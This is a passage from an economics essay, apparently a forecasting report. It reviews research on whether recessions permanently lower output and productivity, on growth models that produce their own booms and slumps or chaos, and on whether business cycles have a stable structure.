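Anzoategui and colleagues then fitted a model to eight American data series from 1984 to 2008, including output, inflation, interest rates and company research spending, and used it to trace what happened up to 2015. TFP fell about 8 percentage points below its trend between 2005 and 2015. They attribute about 6 of those points to research and adoption inside the model, and about 2 to bad luck with technology.

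The recession does not account for all 6 points, because the slowdown began around 2004–05, well before the crisis. The economist John Fernald had pointed this out, and Anzoategui and colleagues accept it. They attribute the early part of the slowdown to research that had become less productive at the start of the decade. They attribute nearly all of the further decline from the end of 2007 to the financial shock behind the recession, which lowered productivity mainly by slowing firms' adoption of technologies.

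Nobody measures adoption for the whole economy, so the researchers inferred this account's central quantity from the other series. Some outside evidence supports them, since the fees that American companies paid to license university inventions fell during the recession and had not recovered by 2014. In the fitted model, adoption also responds to the cycle about half as strongly as it did in the 26 technologies, so they have not obviously exaggerated the response. Moran and Queralto add that swings in business research spending tend to come before swings in TFP. This fits the theory, though companies may also spend more on research when they expect good years.

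Anzoategui and colleagues do not claim that every recession does lasting damage. In the severe recession of 1981–82, the four American technologies they could follow spread more slowly than at any other time before 2003. But output recovered quickly, helped by tax cuts and lower interest rates, and productivity suffered no tangible harm. Slow adoption seems to do lasting damage only when the slump itself lasts. After 2008, interest rates were already too close to zero to fall much further, which in the model makes the loss of technology larger. Unused technologies also piled up, so they expected productivity growth to pick up if demand did.

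### Recessions in other countries

A single country has too few recessions to show what usually happens afterwards, so Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, used a panel of 190 countries. They estimated how growth in a typical country changes during and after a crisis, then added up the changes to find the eventual effect on the level of output. A currency crisis left output about 5% lower, a banking crisis about 10% lower, and both together about 15% lower. Countries regained part of the output they lost in civil wars, but no significant part of what they lost in financial crises.

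In *The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions*, Cerra and Saxena (2018) later used data from 1974 to 2012 to extend the claim to all types of recession, including those that follow shocks from abroad or small mistakes in economic policy. They also found that countries did not typically have booms before their crises and recessions, which addresses the objection that output may have been unsustainably high beforehand, making the old path an unfair comparison.

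The method could produce some of this result. An equation for growth rates treats a loss of output as permanent unless later growth is visibly faster, and a slow recovery spread over ten years is easy to miss, as it was in the American data. In *Is Economic Recovery a Myth?*, Teulings and Zubanov showed that such estimates are very sensitive to errors in the equation. They instead measured output directly in each year after a crisis, corrected for a bias this introduces, and applied the method to 99 countries from 1974 to 2001. They still found that an average banking crisis reduced output by about 10%, with little sign of recovery. That loss is more than the larger of the two AI estimates would add to output in a decade.

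In *Hysteresis and Business Cycles*, Cerra, Fatás and Saxena (2023) review the research on hysteresis, an effect that outlasts its cause. They note that output in the advanced economies stayed far below its pre-crisis trend for more than a decade after 2008, which fits this pattern. They conclude that governments and central banks should fight recessions harder, and that keeping demand strong in good times could raise output permanently. The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker, because most of the research concerns crises, and a boom, unlike a banking crisis, has no clear date from which to measure its effects.

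Recessions may permanently reduce employment but not productivity. *Estimating Hysteresis Effects* (Furlanetto, Lepetit and colleagues, 2025) separates US demand shocks that fade from those that permanently lower output. The shocks with permanent effects reduced employment and investment for good but left output per worker largely unchanged. People who had been out of work for a long time stopped looking, and the least productive workers suffered most. These results are hard to reconcile with the 6-point loss of TFP in the adoption model. Part of the reason could be that average productivity rises when the least productive workers drop out, which would hide some of the damage from slower adoption.

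### The plucking model

Milton Friedman instead compared output to a string stretched along the underside of a board. The board represents the most the economy can produce. Every so often something plucks the string down, and it then springs back. If he is right, a large recovery should follow a deep recession, but the size of a boom should not help predict the size of the next recession.

Dupraz, Nakamura and Steinsson (2019), in *A Plucking Model of Business Cycles*, tested this on American unemployment from 1948 to 2018, a period with ten contractions by their count. For each extra percentage point that unemployment rose in a contraction, it later fell by an extra 1.09 points on average. The size of the rise explained 58% of the variation in the falls that followed. But they found no significant link between how far unemployment fell in an expansion and how far it rose in the next contraction,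 and long expansions didn't lead to worse recessions either.

They explain the pattern by the way wages adjust. Employers raise pay in good times but rarely cut it in bad times, when they employ fewer people instead. Unemployment therefore rises far above its normal level but never falls far below it. Without shocks, average unemployment in their model drops from 5.8% to 4.6%. So recessions lower average output in the long run here too, even though each one ends in full recovery, because the economy spends part of its time below the ceiling and none above it.

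The pandemic recession, which came after their data end, fits the pattern. US unemployment rose from 3.5% in February 2020 to 14.8% that April, and was back at 3.5% by July 2022.

But a full recovery in unemployment does not imply a full recovery in output. The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. In a labour force of 100 with 5% unemployment, 95 people have jobs. If a recession drives three people to give up looking and unemployment then returns to 5%, only about 92 have jobs, and output is 3% lower at the same output per worker. The rate also doesn't show which technologies those 92 are using. Output may recover fully to Friedman's ceiling after the ceiling itself has fallen, so the plucking evidence is compatible with the kind of lasting losses that Furlanetto and colleagues describe.

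### When the slowdown comes first

Years of weak output after a recession do not prove that the recession caused the weakness. Growth might have slowed anyway, and people's expectation of that slowdown may have caused the recession.

Suppose an economy keeps capital worth three times its yearly output. To maintain that ratio while growing 3% a year, it must add capital worth 9% of output every year. If firms learn that growth will be only 2%, they need to add 6%. Investment falls by 3% of output, enough to start a recession if no other spending replaces it. Output then stays below its old path, as it would if the recession had caused permanent harm.

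Whether other spending would replace it depends on interest rates. When people expect slower growth, interest rates should fall and encourage spending, just as news of faster growth raised rates and cut investment in the model by Edge and colleagues. This explanation is therefore most plausible when interest rates cannot fall far enough, as after 2008. Chen, Mrkaic and Nabar (2019), in *The Global Economic Recovery 10 Years After the 2008 Financial Crisis*, found lasting losses both in countries that had a banking crisis and in those that did not. A worldwide productivity slowdown that had already begun could explain this, as could the collapse in trade and investment that spread the recession between countries.

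The argument is weaker for recessions that began with a sudden event abroad, since nobody foresaw those events. Cerra and Saxena found permanent losses after these recessions too. Their earlier work also found that the losses from financial crises held up whether or not they assumed the crisis came from outside. Slow growth causing recessions probably inflates the estimated damage but doesn't account for all of it.

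### What a forecaster can rely on

The lasting cost of banking crises is the most thoroughly tested of these results, since researchers who doubted the original method got the same 10%. The claim that every recession leaves a permanent mark is much less secure. American productivity recovered after the 1981–82 recession. The 2020 recession was deeper, and Cerra and colleagues wrote while economists were worried about lasting harm from the pandemic, but by 2023 American output had passed the level that the Congressional Budget Office had projected in January 2020. Productivity has also grown faster since the end of 2019 than in the fifteen years before. Generous government support probably helped, as the adoption theory would predict. The pandemic also forced many firms to adopt remote-working tools quickly, whereas firms usually adopt technology more slowly in a slump.

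Assuming a fixed trend therefore understates the uncertainty of a ten-year forecast, and assuming a pure random walk probably overstates it for the United States. If about half of each shock lasts, as in Comin and Gertler's simulations, the standard error after ten years is 4.3%, and ordinary shocks would put output at least 6.8% above the forecast about one time in eighteen. If the lasting damage from recessions falls mainly on employment, as Furlanetto and colleagues find, AI's effect might be easier to see in output per worker than in total output.

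## Can growth with feedback produce booms and slumps without any outside shock?

Recessions in Comin and Gertler's model begin with an outside shock, but other growth models can produce booms and slumps without one. Some produce a limit cycle, a pattern of booms and slumps that repeats by itself, and others produce swings that never repeat. If real economies worked this way, an AI boom could end in a slowdown without an outside shock, and forecasters could fail to predict it.

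### Inventions held back for a boom

*Implementation Cycles* (Shleifer, 1986) describes a model economy in which firms in different industries make inventions at different times and choose when to introduce them. Imitators soon copy each invention, so its owner earns high profits only briefly and wants to earn them in a boom, when customers have more money to spend. When many firms introduce their inventions together, they raise incomes across the economy and create the boom they were waiting for.

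Suppose, for illustration, that each year's inventions raise total spending by 2.5% once firms introduce them. An inventor earns profits for only one year, in proportion to total spending, and the interest rate is 3.5%. If all firms introduce their inventions immediately, spending grows by 2.5% a year. Waiting a year would raise an inventor's profit by 2.5% but cost 3.5% in interest, so nobody waits.

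If everyone expects a boom every three years, spending is flat for two years and then jumps by 7.7%. Even an inventor who must wait two years for the boom gains by waiting, because two years' interest is 7.1%. A boom every two years is also possible, because the gain of 5.1% exceeds one year's interest of 3.5%. A boom every four years is not, because the longest wait gains 10.4%, less than the 10.9% interest over three years. The same firms with the same inventions can therefore produce steady growth, a two-year cycle or a three-year cycle, depending on what they expect, so a forecaster could not tell which will occur from the technology alone.

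In Shleifer's model, the usual government policy of smoothing out booms and slumps can do harm. Informed policy sometimes makes people better off, but if firms need a large boom to cover the fixed cost of introducing an invention, a government that prevents booms can stop technical progress.

The theory has serious gaps as an account of real business cycles. Francois and Lloyd-Ellis (2003), in *Co-movement, Capital and Contracts*, object that it allows so many possible cycles that its predictions are imprecise, and that it produces booms and slowdowns but no falls in output. It also fails if firms can store goods, because they would then produce before the boom, when costs are low, and sell during it, which would undo the cycle.

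Francois and Lloyd-Ellis fix the model by making innovation take up workers' time. Just before a boom, skilled workers leave production to develop new ideas, so output falls and some machines stand idle. Firms then introduce the ideas together and output jumps. The model now produces a real recession, but innovative effort rises during it, whereas companies' recorded research spending usually falls in recessions. Francois and Lloyd-Ellis define innovation to include work that never appears in research budgets, which makes their account hard to test.

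Holding back an invention is also risky if firms disagree about where the economy is going. *Implementation Cycles in the New Economy*, a discussion paper on the American boom of the 1990s, argues that uncertainty about trend growth led firms to introduce inventions early, and that this suspended the cycle for a time.

### Accumulating, then innovating

The model in Matsuyama's *Growing Through Cycles* (1999) has no delays. The economy alternates between adding capital and adding new products, because each creates the conditions for the other. While capital is scarce relative to the range of products, a new product cannot earn back its launch cost, so firms launch none and the economy grows by building more machines. Once there is enough capital to make launches profitable, firms launch many products at once. This spreads the capital over a wider range of products, and launches stop again.

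Gardini, Sushko and Naimzada (2008), in *Growing through chaotic intervals*, write this as a rule for *x*, the amount of capital per product, scaled so that launches become profitable when *x* passes 1:

*if x is below 1: next x = G × x^(1 − 1/η)*

*if x is above 1: next x = G × x / (1 + c(x − 1))*

*G* is the factor by which the economy grows each period when it grows steadily. η measures how strongly customers respond to prices, and it determines *c*. Matsuyama considers values of η between 5 and 20 plausible. When η is 5, *c* is 2.44.

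If *G* is 1.1, *x* ends up alternating between about 0.99 and 1.09. The capital stock grows by 10.3% in the accumulation period. In the innovation period it grows by 10.0% while the number of products rises by 21%. Average growth is about 10.2% a period, compared with 10% in steady growth. This illustrates Matsuyama's result that the economy grows faster along the cycle. A period lasts as long as an inventor's monopoly, which could be a decade or more.

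Gardini and colleagues worked out what happens at other values. With η at 5, the model behaves as follows.

| Growth factor *G* | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Innovation stops, and so does growth |
| 1 to about 1.07 | Irregular movement among four bands of values |
| About 1.07 to 1.44 | Regular alternation between two values |
| Above 1.44 | Steady growth |

Economists would expect irregular swings if they estimated *G* at 1.05 and a perfectly regular cycle if they estimated it at 1.10, but no one can measure *G* that finely. *Robust Cyclical Growth* likewise finds that similar parameter values can make the two-period cycle either stable or unstable.

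The alternation does not depend on Matsuyama's simple assumption about saving, because it also appears in *Growing through Cycles in an Infinitely Lived Agent Economy* (1999), where households plan over an infinite future. But output never falls in the model, and the economy always uses all its workers and machines. Francois and Lloyd-Ellis consider the model useful for long episodes, such as the American productivity slowdown, but unsuitable for ordinary recessions.

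### Two growth rates and a change of mind

George Evans, Seppo Honkapohja and Paul Romer published a model in 1998 in which the economy can grow at either of two rates, depending on what firms expect. The model assumes that capital goods are worth more in combination, as a computer is worth more with software and a network. If firms expect many new capital goods, developing one more looks profitable, so they invest and growth is fast, which makes their expectation correct. If they expect few, they invest little and growth is slow, so that expectation is also correct.

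The model needs an outside event to move everyone from one belief to the other at the same time. That event is a random signal that has no effect on technology or resources and matters only because people react to it.

Suppose that growth is 3% in the fast phase and 1% in the slow phase, and that each year there is a one-in-ten chance of a switch. If growth is fast today, the best forecast for growth ten years from now is about 2.1%. Even a forecaster who knows the model will be wrong by about a point, whichever phase the economy is in by then.

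The model by Naumann-Woleske and colleagues also has two states, one of expansion and one of contraction. Company managers influence one another's outlook, so optimism and pessimism both sustain themselves. Without any news, the economy would settle permanently in one state. Ordinary news keeps disturbing the economy, which tends to drift towards the boundary between the states, where a small piece of bad news can cause a long contraction. A recent model of the AI investment boom also has two steady states. Other economists have estimated limit cycles directly from American data.

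### A slump while a new technology takes hold

A general-purpose technology usually needs further inventions before firms can use it. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until engineers had redesigned the machines and buildings around them. In 1998 Elhanan Helpman and Manuel Trajtenberg used this idea to explain slumps. When a new general-purpose technology arrives in their model, workers leave production to develop the components it needs. Firms keep using the old technology in the meantime, so output falls. Once there are enough components, firms switch to the new technology and output grows quickly.

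New technologies arrive from outside in this model, so it explains why a slump follows an invention but not when the invention comes. The slump may also be small. In a simulation by Le Van and colleagues, moving a tenth of the workforce from production into research lowers output by 6.8% at once. But rich countries spend only 2–3% of GDP on research. By the same formula, moving 2.5% of the workforce would lower output by about 1.7%. If the move took five years, growth would be about a third of a percentage point lower each year, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation. A larger slump would require firms to move many more workers from production into tasks that don't count as research, such as retraining staff and reorganising offices.

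### When knowledge gets in its own way

Bloom and his co-authors put φ, the effect of existing knowledge on the search for new ideas, at about −2. In October 2026 Le Van and colleagues worked out what happens when φ is far more negative. In their model, some knowledge becomes obsolete every year while researchers add new ideas. A larger stock of knowledge makes new ideas harder to find, but it also raises output and therefore the research budget. If the net effect is mildly negative, the economy returns to steady growth after a disturbance, but if it is strongly negative, innovation overshoots.

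A simple case of the same form shows how. Let *x* be the stock of knowledge relative to its long-run path. Half of it becomes obsolete each period, and new ideas equal *x* to the power −4:

*next x = 0.5x + x^(−4)*

The steady state is the value at which new ideas exactly replace what is lost. That requires *x*^5 = 2, so *x* is about 1.149. The slope of the rule at that point is 0.5 − 4*x*^(−5), which is −1.5. A small deviation therefore changes sign each period and grows by about 50%. Starting from 1.20, *x* takes the values 1.08, 1.27, 1.02, 1.44, 0.95 and 1.69.

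The economy ends up alternating between about 0.96 and 1.65 rather than growing without limit. At 1.65 it keeps 0.83 and finds only 0.13 of new ideas because they are so hard to find, so it falls to 0.96. At 0.96 it keeps 0.48 and finds 1.17 of new ideas, which takes it back to 1.65.

With an exponent of −2, the estimate for the United States, the slope would be −0.5 and each deviation would be half the size of the one before. In this example the cycle needs an exponent below −3. Le Van and colleagues find nearly the same threshold, −2.96, when half of all knowledge becomes obsolete each year and population grows by 10% a year. Neither rate is realistic for a whole economy. With 2% obsolescence, the value in their main simulations, the exponent would have to be nearly −100 to meet their condition. They describe their cyclical parameter values as a "theoretical stress test rather than an empirical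 calibration".

Le Van and colleagues prove that the model has cycles of every length when the exponent is below about −6.64. Many of these cycles are unstable, though, so a path that starts slightly off one moves away from it.

Large swings in knowledge also don't necessarily cause large swings in output. In one of their examples, where research spending responds to output, knowledge alternates between 19% above its long-run path and 12% below it. A 1% rise in knowledge raises output by only 0.1% in that example, so output swings by about 3%.

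These models show that booms and slumps can arise without an outside cause, but not that actual ones do. The cycles of Matsuyama and of Le Van and colleagues depend on everything in the economy moving once a period. If knowledge in the simple case adjusted continuously, it would settle at 1.149, however negative the exponent. The plausibility of the cycles therefore depends heavily on the length of a period. Losing half of all knowledge in a year is implausible. Losing half in a decade, or about 7% a year, may happen in some industries, but researchers would then have to respond to changes only once every ten years.

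A regular cycle would also be easy to forecast, and forecasters' record suggests that no such cycle exists. When American output is above trend in one year, it is usually above trend in the next, so the data rule out a cycle that alternates yearly between boom and slump. If growth does generate cycles, either shocks disturb them or they are irregular by nature.

### Irregular without being random

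Mathematicians call a rule chaotic if it contains nothing random and yet small differences in the starting point grow until they dominate the outcome. The standard example is

*next x = 4x(1 − x)*

where *x* lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that the true starting value is 0.3000 and a forecaster measures it as 0.3001.

| Step | True path | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3001 |
| 5 | 0.088 | 0.086 |
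| 10 | 0.043 | 0.010 |
| 12 | 0.554 | 0.147 |
| 13 | 0.988 | 0.500 |
| 14 | 0.046 | 1.000 |

The error roughly doubles at each step on average. After thirteen doublings, an error of 0.0001 grows to about 0.8, nearly the whole range of possible values. From then on the forecast is useless, even though the forecaster knows the rule exactly. Measuring the starting value ten times as precisely would extend the forecast by only three or four steps.

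A chaotic economy would be highly predictable in the short run, and better data would always extend the forecast a little. Random shocks limit forecasts differently, because even a perfect measurement of today's output would not help anyone foresee them. Forecasters of output have not seen the short-run predictability that chaos implies, though revisions to the figures are large enough to hide it.

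Chaos can be mild. In Matsuyama's model with *G* at 1.05, the economy visits four bands of values in a fixed order, and only its position within each band is unpredictable. Gardini and colleagues point out that, from a distance, such an economy would look regular with small random shocks added, although the model contains no shocks. Someone studying the data could easily mistake movements the economy produced itself for the effects of chance.

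### Looking for chaos in economic data

The values that *x* takes under the rule 4*x*(1 − *x*) have no correlation from one step to the next, so standard statistical methods would classify them as noise. Plotting each value against the one before reveals the structure, because all the points lie on a single curve. Tests for chaos are designed to detect this kind of hidden order. One measures how fast similar stretches of data later diverge. Another estimates the dimension of the data, which is roughly the number of variables needed to describe its movement. The estimate stays low for a chaotic series but keeps rising for pure noise as the test uses longer stretches.

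William Brock and Chera Sayers applied such tests to American data in 1988. They found signs that several series, including unemployment and industrial production, do not follow simple linear rules, but only weak evidence of chaos. Also in 1988, Murray Frank, Ramazan Gençay and Thanasis Stengos found no chaos in the output of West Germany, Italy, Japan and Britain. William Barnett and Ping Chen reported chaos in American money-supply figures. In 1990 James Ramsey, Sayers and Philip Rothman re-examined that evidence and concluded that the small sample had biased the estimates.

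Economic series are too short for these tests to settle much. The physicists Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle showed in 1992 that the usual dimension test cannot detect a dimension above about 2 × log₁₀*N* in a series of *N* observations. Brock and Sayers had about 160 quarterly observations of American output, which put the ceiling at 4.4. There are now about 320, which raises it to 5.0. The test therefore could not distinguish a chaotic economy driven by more than five variables from a random one.

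Measurement error obscures any curve the points might lie on. The tests also require a series without a trend, so the result can depend on how the economist removed the trend. Failing to find chaos is therefore only weak evidence against it, though there is no good evidence that output is chaotic.

*Toward a new AI winter?* (2025) cites reports of chaos in patent counts for semiconductors, software and biotechnology. Patent counts are noisy too, and noise also makes similar stretches of data diverge, so these reports face the same difficulty. The paper's own model includes supply, demand and investment for each of several related technologies. High investment makes a single market oscillate, and when the technologies also stimulate one another, the booms and busts become chaotic. The paper warns that AI could enter another "AI winter", a period in which funding and interest collapse, in this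 way. But nobody has estimated the model's investment and diffusion rates for AI, so the model cannot show whether the industry is near the chaotic range.

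## Do business cycles have a stable underlying structure?

A forecaster can learn from past booms and recessions only if later ones resemble them. Economists have argued for a century about what, if anything, stays the same from one cycle to the next. It could be which parts of the economy rise and fall together, how long booms last, how deep recessions go or what sets them off, and each would support a different kind of forecast.

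### Catalogues, lottery numbers and a rocking horse

In 1946 Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell of the NBER published *Measuring Business Cycles*, which tried to describe cycles from the data alone. They marked the peaks and troughs in a large collection of economic series, split each cycle into nine stages and averaged the stages across cycles. Most series rose and fell at roughly the same time, and some regularly turned before the others. The length of a cycle was much less regular. Burns and Mitchell called cycles recurrent but not periodic, and their definition allowed for lengths from just over a year to ten or twelve years.

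The economist Tjalling Koopmans reviewed the book in 1947 under the title "Measurement Without Theory". He objected that without a theory of why people behave as they do, nobody can tell which regularities will last. Suppose orders for new machines usually fall a few months before employment does. A forecaster can use this as a warning without understanding why it happens. But if firms begin to rent machines instead of buying them, only someone who knows why firms ordered machines can judge whether the warning will still work.

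The Russian economist Eugen Slutsky showed in 1927 that chance can produce something that looks like a cycle. He took digits drawn in a Soviet lottery and added them up ten at a time, moving along one digit for each new total. Successive totals share nine of their ten digits, so the total rises and falls gradually. One stretch of the resulting series closely resembled an index of English business activity from 1855 to 1877.

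In 1933 the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch combined random shocks with a stable system. He compared the economy to a rocking horse that someone hits with a stick from time to time. The blows are irregular, but the horse's build determines how it rocks. A simple rule of this kind, for the gap between output and its trend, is

*gap this year = 1.26 × last year's gap − 0.64 × the gap the year before + new shock*

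The table shows the effect of a single shock that raises output by 1%, under this rule and under one in which 70% of any gap remains from one year to the next.

| Years after the shock | Gap if 70% remains each year | Gap in the rocking economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| 2 | 0.49% | 0.95% |
| 4 | 0.24% | −0.12% |
| 6 | 0.12% | −0.42% |
| 8 | 0.06% | −0.08% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 0.15% |

Under the 70% rule, a boom fades. In the rocking economy, a boom leads to a slump about six years later, so a forecaster who sees the boom can predict the slump. Each swing lasts about nine and a half years, and the swings die away unless new shocks keep them going, whereas the limit cycles of growth theory would continue without shocks. Frisch did not show that real economies behave this way, and in 2007 Stefano Zambelli found that even Frisch's own model returns to equilibrium without oscillating.

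### One pattern or several causes?

Robert Lucas argued in 1977 that business cycles are "all alike" in the way economic series move together. In a typical recession, output, hours and investment all fall, and investment falls furthest. Lucas thought this similarity pointed towards a single explanation, though he did not claim that cycles were alike in length or depth.

In "Are Business Cycles All Alike?" (1986), Olivier Blanchard and Mark Watson sorted the shocks to the postwar American economy into changes in government budgets, money, private demand and supply, and found that all four mattered about equally. Many of the shocks were small and a few were large. A forecaster who watches for whatever caused the last recession will therefore often miss the next one.

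Lucas could still be right about co-movement. A jump in oil prices and a rise in interest rates are different events, but both lead households to put off buying cars and houses, and carmakers and builders then cut jobs and investment. Angeletos, Collard and Dellas (2020), in *Business-Cycle Anatomy*, looked for a common pattern without assuming its causes in advance. They took ten quarterly American series from 1955 to 2017 and estimated equations that predict each series from the recent values of all ten. They then searched for the combination of prediction errors, or surprises, that accounts for the most movement in unemployment over periods of 1.5 to 8 years, the usual range for the business cycle.

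| Series | Share of short-run movement explained (1.5 to 8 years) | Share of long-run movement explained (20 years or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 74% | 22% |
| Investment | 61% | 5% |
| Output | 58% | 5% |
| Hours worked | 47% | 5% |
| Labour productivity | 24% | 4% |
| Consumption (excluding durable goods) | 20% | 4% |
| Inflation | 7% | 5% |
| TFP | 6% | 4% |

The search guarantees a high figure for unemployment, so the evidence is in the other rows. When Angeletos and colleagues aimed the search at output, investment or hours instead, they got almost the same result. The unemployment path implied by each search had a correlation of at least 0.94 with the original. They call the common pattern the main business-cycle shock, but several causes that spread through the economy in the same way would produce the same pattern.

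This shock's effect on activity peaks within a year and soon fades. Conversely, the combination of surprises that explains nearly all long-run movement in TFP accounts for less than 10% of the movement in unemployment and investment over the first two years. So the forces behind recessions and long-run growth seem to be largely separate.

That fits poorly with the theory that recessions do lasting damage to productivity by slowing the adoption of technology. It does not refute the theory, because the long-run estimates are imprecise (for output, they range from 0.7% to 17%) and the two columns leave out movements lasting 8 to 20 years, where much of the damage after 2008 would appear.

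In *An American Macroeconomic Picture* (2024), Forni, Gambetti and colleagues used 114 American data series from 1961 to 2019 and found two patterns instead of one. A demand shock moved output and prices in the same direction and had effects that faded, while a supply shock moved them in opposite directions and had lasting effects. Both explained sizeable parts of the business cycle, and a third shock added little. The demand shock mattered most for investment and unemployment, and the supply shock mattered most for consumption.

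Their demand shock affects inflation partly by design, since they chose the combination of surprises that moves output and inflation together the most. But they also tried a method that ignored prices and separated lasting shocks from temporary ones, and it produced nearly the same pair of shocks. They think their results differ from those of Angeletos and colleagues because the smaller model has too little information to recover the true shocks. Granese (2024) makes the same objection in *Two Main Business Cycle Shocks are Better than One*.

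The dispute affects what a forecaster should expect from news about a technology. Angeletos and colleagues estimate that news about future TFP accounts for about 10% of the movement in unemployment. Forni and colleagues find that their supply shock behaves much like such news. If Forni and colleagues are right, people who expect a technology to make them richer could raise their spending years before productivity improves, and this would be a regular part of the business cycle.

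### Is there a nine-year cycle?

Both of these studies describe how shocks spread, and neither requires a boom to cause the next slump. Beaudry, Galizia and Portier (2018, published in final form in 2020), in *Putting the Cycle Back into Business Cycle Analysis*, argue that booms do cause slumps. Using the NBER's recession dates since 1946, they found that the chance of another recession rose until 36 to 40 quarters after the last one, fell until about 56 to 60 quarters, then rose again.

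They then split hours worked per person from 1948 to 2015 into waves of different lengths and measured the strength of each. Waves of about nine and a half years were stronger than those slightly longer or shorter. Unemployment, the use of factory capacity and the extra interest that risky borrowers pay all showed a similar peak. Output showed little sign of this peak, even after they removed its trend, and they put this down to the behaviour of productivity.

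They explain the hump with a model in which households borrow to buy houses and durable goods such as cars. In a boom, unemployment is low, so banks consider lending safe and charge lower interest rates. Households buy more, which keeps unemployment low. After some years they own so much that they want to buy less, even at low interest rates. Unemployment then rises, banks raise their rates, and purchases fall further, until houses and cars have worn out enough for people to start buying again.

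When Beaudry and colleagues fitted the model to the data, the best-fitting version produced a limit cycle. Without shocks, hours worked rise for 23 quarters, fall for about 15, and then repeat the pattern. With shocks, the length of each cycle varies so much that the simulated series looks like real data. This answers an old objection that limit cycles would be far more regular than actual recessions. The shocks also make the swings slightly smaller, since removing them raises the variance of hours from 6.9 to 7.5.

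The result depends on which waves the model is fitted to. Beaudry and colleagues fitted it to waves lasting up to 50 quarters. In a simpler version without a limit cycle, only 14% of a shock then lasts into the next quarter, so the economy itself produces most of the swings. If the same version is fitted only to waves of up to 32 quarters, the usual limit, 99% of a shock lasts, and nearly all the persistence comes from outside the economy. When they raised the limit to 100 quarters in their preferred version, the model again relied mainly on persistent shocks and no longer reproduced the hump. They argue that such slow movements come from changes unrelated to the business cycle, such as an ageing population, and they do not regard their estimate as definitive.

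In *Turning Point and Oscillatory Cycles*, Kulish and Pagan (2019) retested the evidence and doubted that the nine-to-ten-year cycle exists. Waves of that length explained only 0.9% of the variance of hours, and counting the main troughs in the same series gave an average cycle of about 23 quarters. They also objected to the recession probabilities of Beaudry and colleagues, who had counted a recession at any time within three to five quarters of the target date. The widest window made "recession" periods four times as common as they really were. When Kulish and Pagan used the recession dates themselves, the probability peaked about 18 quarters after a recession.

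They also generated 270 quarters of artificial data from a rule in which 92% of each gap remains after a quarter. The rule contains no cycle, but the same smoothing method produced apparent waves of nine to ten years. Slutsky's totals had also shown that processing data can create a cycle.

Beaudry and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They compared the hump with the best-fitting rule of that kind and found that the rule would produce a hump that pronounced by chance less than 5% of the time, and less than 1% in some versions of the test. But they tried several versions, and in some they placed the test exactly where the hump was highest, which makes a low percentage more likely.

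The sample is also very short for this purpose. In 270 quarters, a wave of 38.6 quarters repeats seven times and one of 54 quarters repeats five times. The main test compares the strength of these two waves, so the evidence depends on the difference between seven repetitions and five.

A forecaster who believed in the nine-and-a-half-year cycle could have counted forward from the June 2009 trough and expected the next one around the end of 2018. The next recession came close to that date, in early 2020, but a virus caused it. With so few cycles, one or two such coincidences can make a pattern look convincing.

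### Do expansions die of old age?

If booms create the conditions for slumps, an expansion should become more likely to end as it gets older. Francis Diebold and Glenn Rudebusch tested this in several papers in the early 1990s. They found the pattern in American expansions before the Second World War, but no clear sign of it in those after the war. Postwar recessions, by contrast, became more likely to end the longer they lasted.

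The NBER's business cycle dates allow a rough check with later data. The twelve expansions that ended between 1945 and 2020 lasted 64 months on average. If an expansion's chance of ending didn't depend on its age, that average would imply about a 17% chance of ending in any given year. Six of the twelve ended within four years. Counting all the months in which an expansion could have ended, the chance was about 14% a year during the first four years and 22% a year after that.

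This looks like ageing, but with only six endings in each group, the later rate would have to be about three times the earlier one to make chance an unlikely explanation. The American expansion that began in April 2020 is now more than six and a half years old. Its age is a reason to raise the estimated risk of a recession in the next year from one in six to perhaps one in five, but that difference is too small to be very useful.

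The economist Rudi Dornbusch said in 1997 that none of the recent American expansions had died of old age, because the Federal Reserve had murdered them all. If interest-rate rises usually end expansions, then when an expansion ends depends on inflation and the central bank's decisions, not on how long it has lasted.

### Has the structure changed?

Four-quarter growth in US GDP had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points from 1960 to 1983 and 1.6 points from 1984 to 2001. Economists called the calmer period the Great Moderation. In a 2002 study, James Stock and Mark Watson attributed 20–30% of the decline to better policy, another 20–30% to smaller shocks to productivity and commodity prices, and the remaining 40–60% to good luck that they could not identify.

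Forecasters could not tell from the calm years alone how much of the calm would last. In the year to mid-2009, American output fell by about 4%, roughly seven percentage points below average growth in the calm years. A forecaster who assumed the calm was permanent would have put this more than four standard deviations below average, which should almost never happen. Based on the volatility of the earlier period, it was fewer than three.

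The economy may have worked much the same way in the 2008 crisis as it had before. In 2012 Stock and Watson fitted a model to about 200 American economic series up to 2007 and applied it to the recession. They concluded that the shocks were larger versions of earlier ones, especially in finance, and that the economy responded to them in much the usual way. On this evidence, a forecaster who knew the size of the shocks could have predicted how the main series would move together, but nobody knew their size in advance.

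Even the usual co-movement broke down in the pandemic. In an ordinary recession, households cut back on cars, furniture and houses but keep spending on services such as haircuts and meals out. In 2020, spending on services collapsed, while spending on durable goods fell only briefly and then boomed. Government payments also raised household incomes, which usually fall in a recession.

The pattern has changed over several centuries. *A Millennium of UK Business Cycles* (Ferreira, Mumtaz and Pinter, 2025) applies a version of the main-shock method to British output, prices and money from 1271 to 2022, and lets the equations change over time. Before 1900, the shock that explained most of the short-run movement in output typically lowered output and raised prices, as a bad harvest or a war would. After 1900, it moved output and prices in the same direction, as a change in demand does.

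Output was most volatile in the seventeenth century, a time of civil war and failed harvests, when a typical shock changed output per person by about 5%. Apart from a spike during the pandemic, it has been less volatile since, even in the twentieth century. Ferreira and colleagues link the change in the type of shock to paper money and active government policy. The early figures are rough reconstructions, although the method gives extreme values less weight. Three data series also don't allow causes to be separated as finely as ten or 114 would.

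Since the Second World War, the way most series move together has been stable enough for Lucas's claim to hold, except during the pandemic. But this evidence covers only about a dozen recessions in a country with one kind of economy and one kind of central bank.

### Long waves of technology

Some economists believe that much longer cycles exist and that technology drives them. The Soviet economist Nikolai Kondratiev argued in the 1920s that prices, interest rates and some measures of production moved in waves of about 50 years. His data went back to the late eighteenth century and covered two and a half waves.

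In *Business Cycles* (1939), Joseph Schumpeter attributed long waves in the economy to clusters of inventions, such as steam and cotton, then railways, then electricity and chemicals. He argued that each cluster brings decades of fast growth, which ends when firms have used up its possibilities. Simon Kuznets objected in a 1940 review that Schumpeter had not shown why great innovations should arrive together every 50 years, or that production followed such waves.

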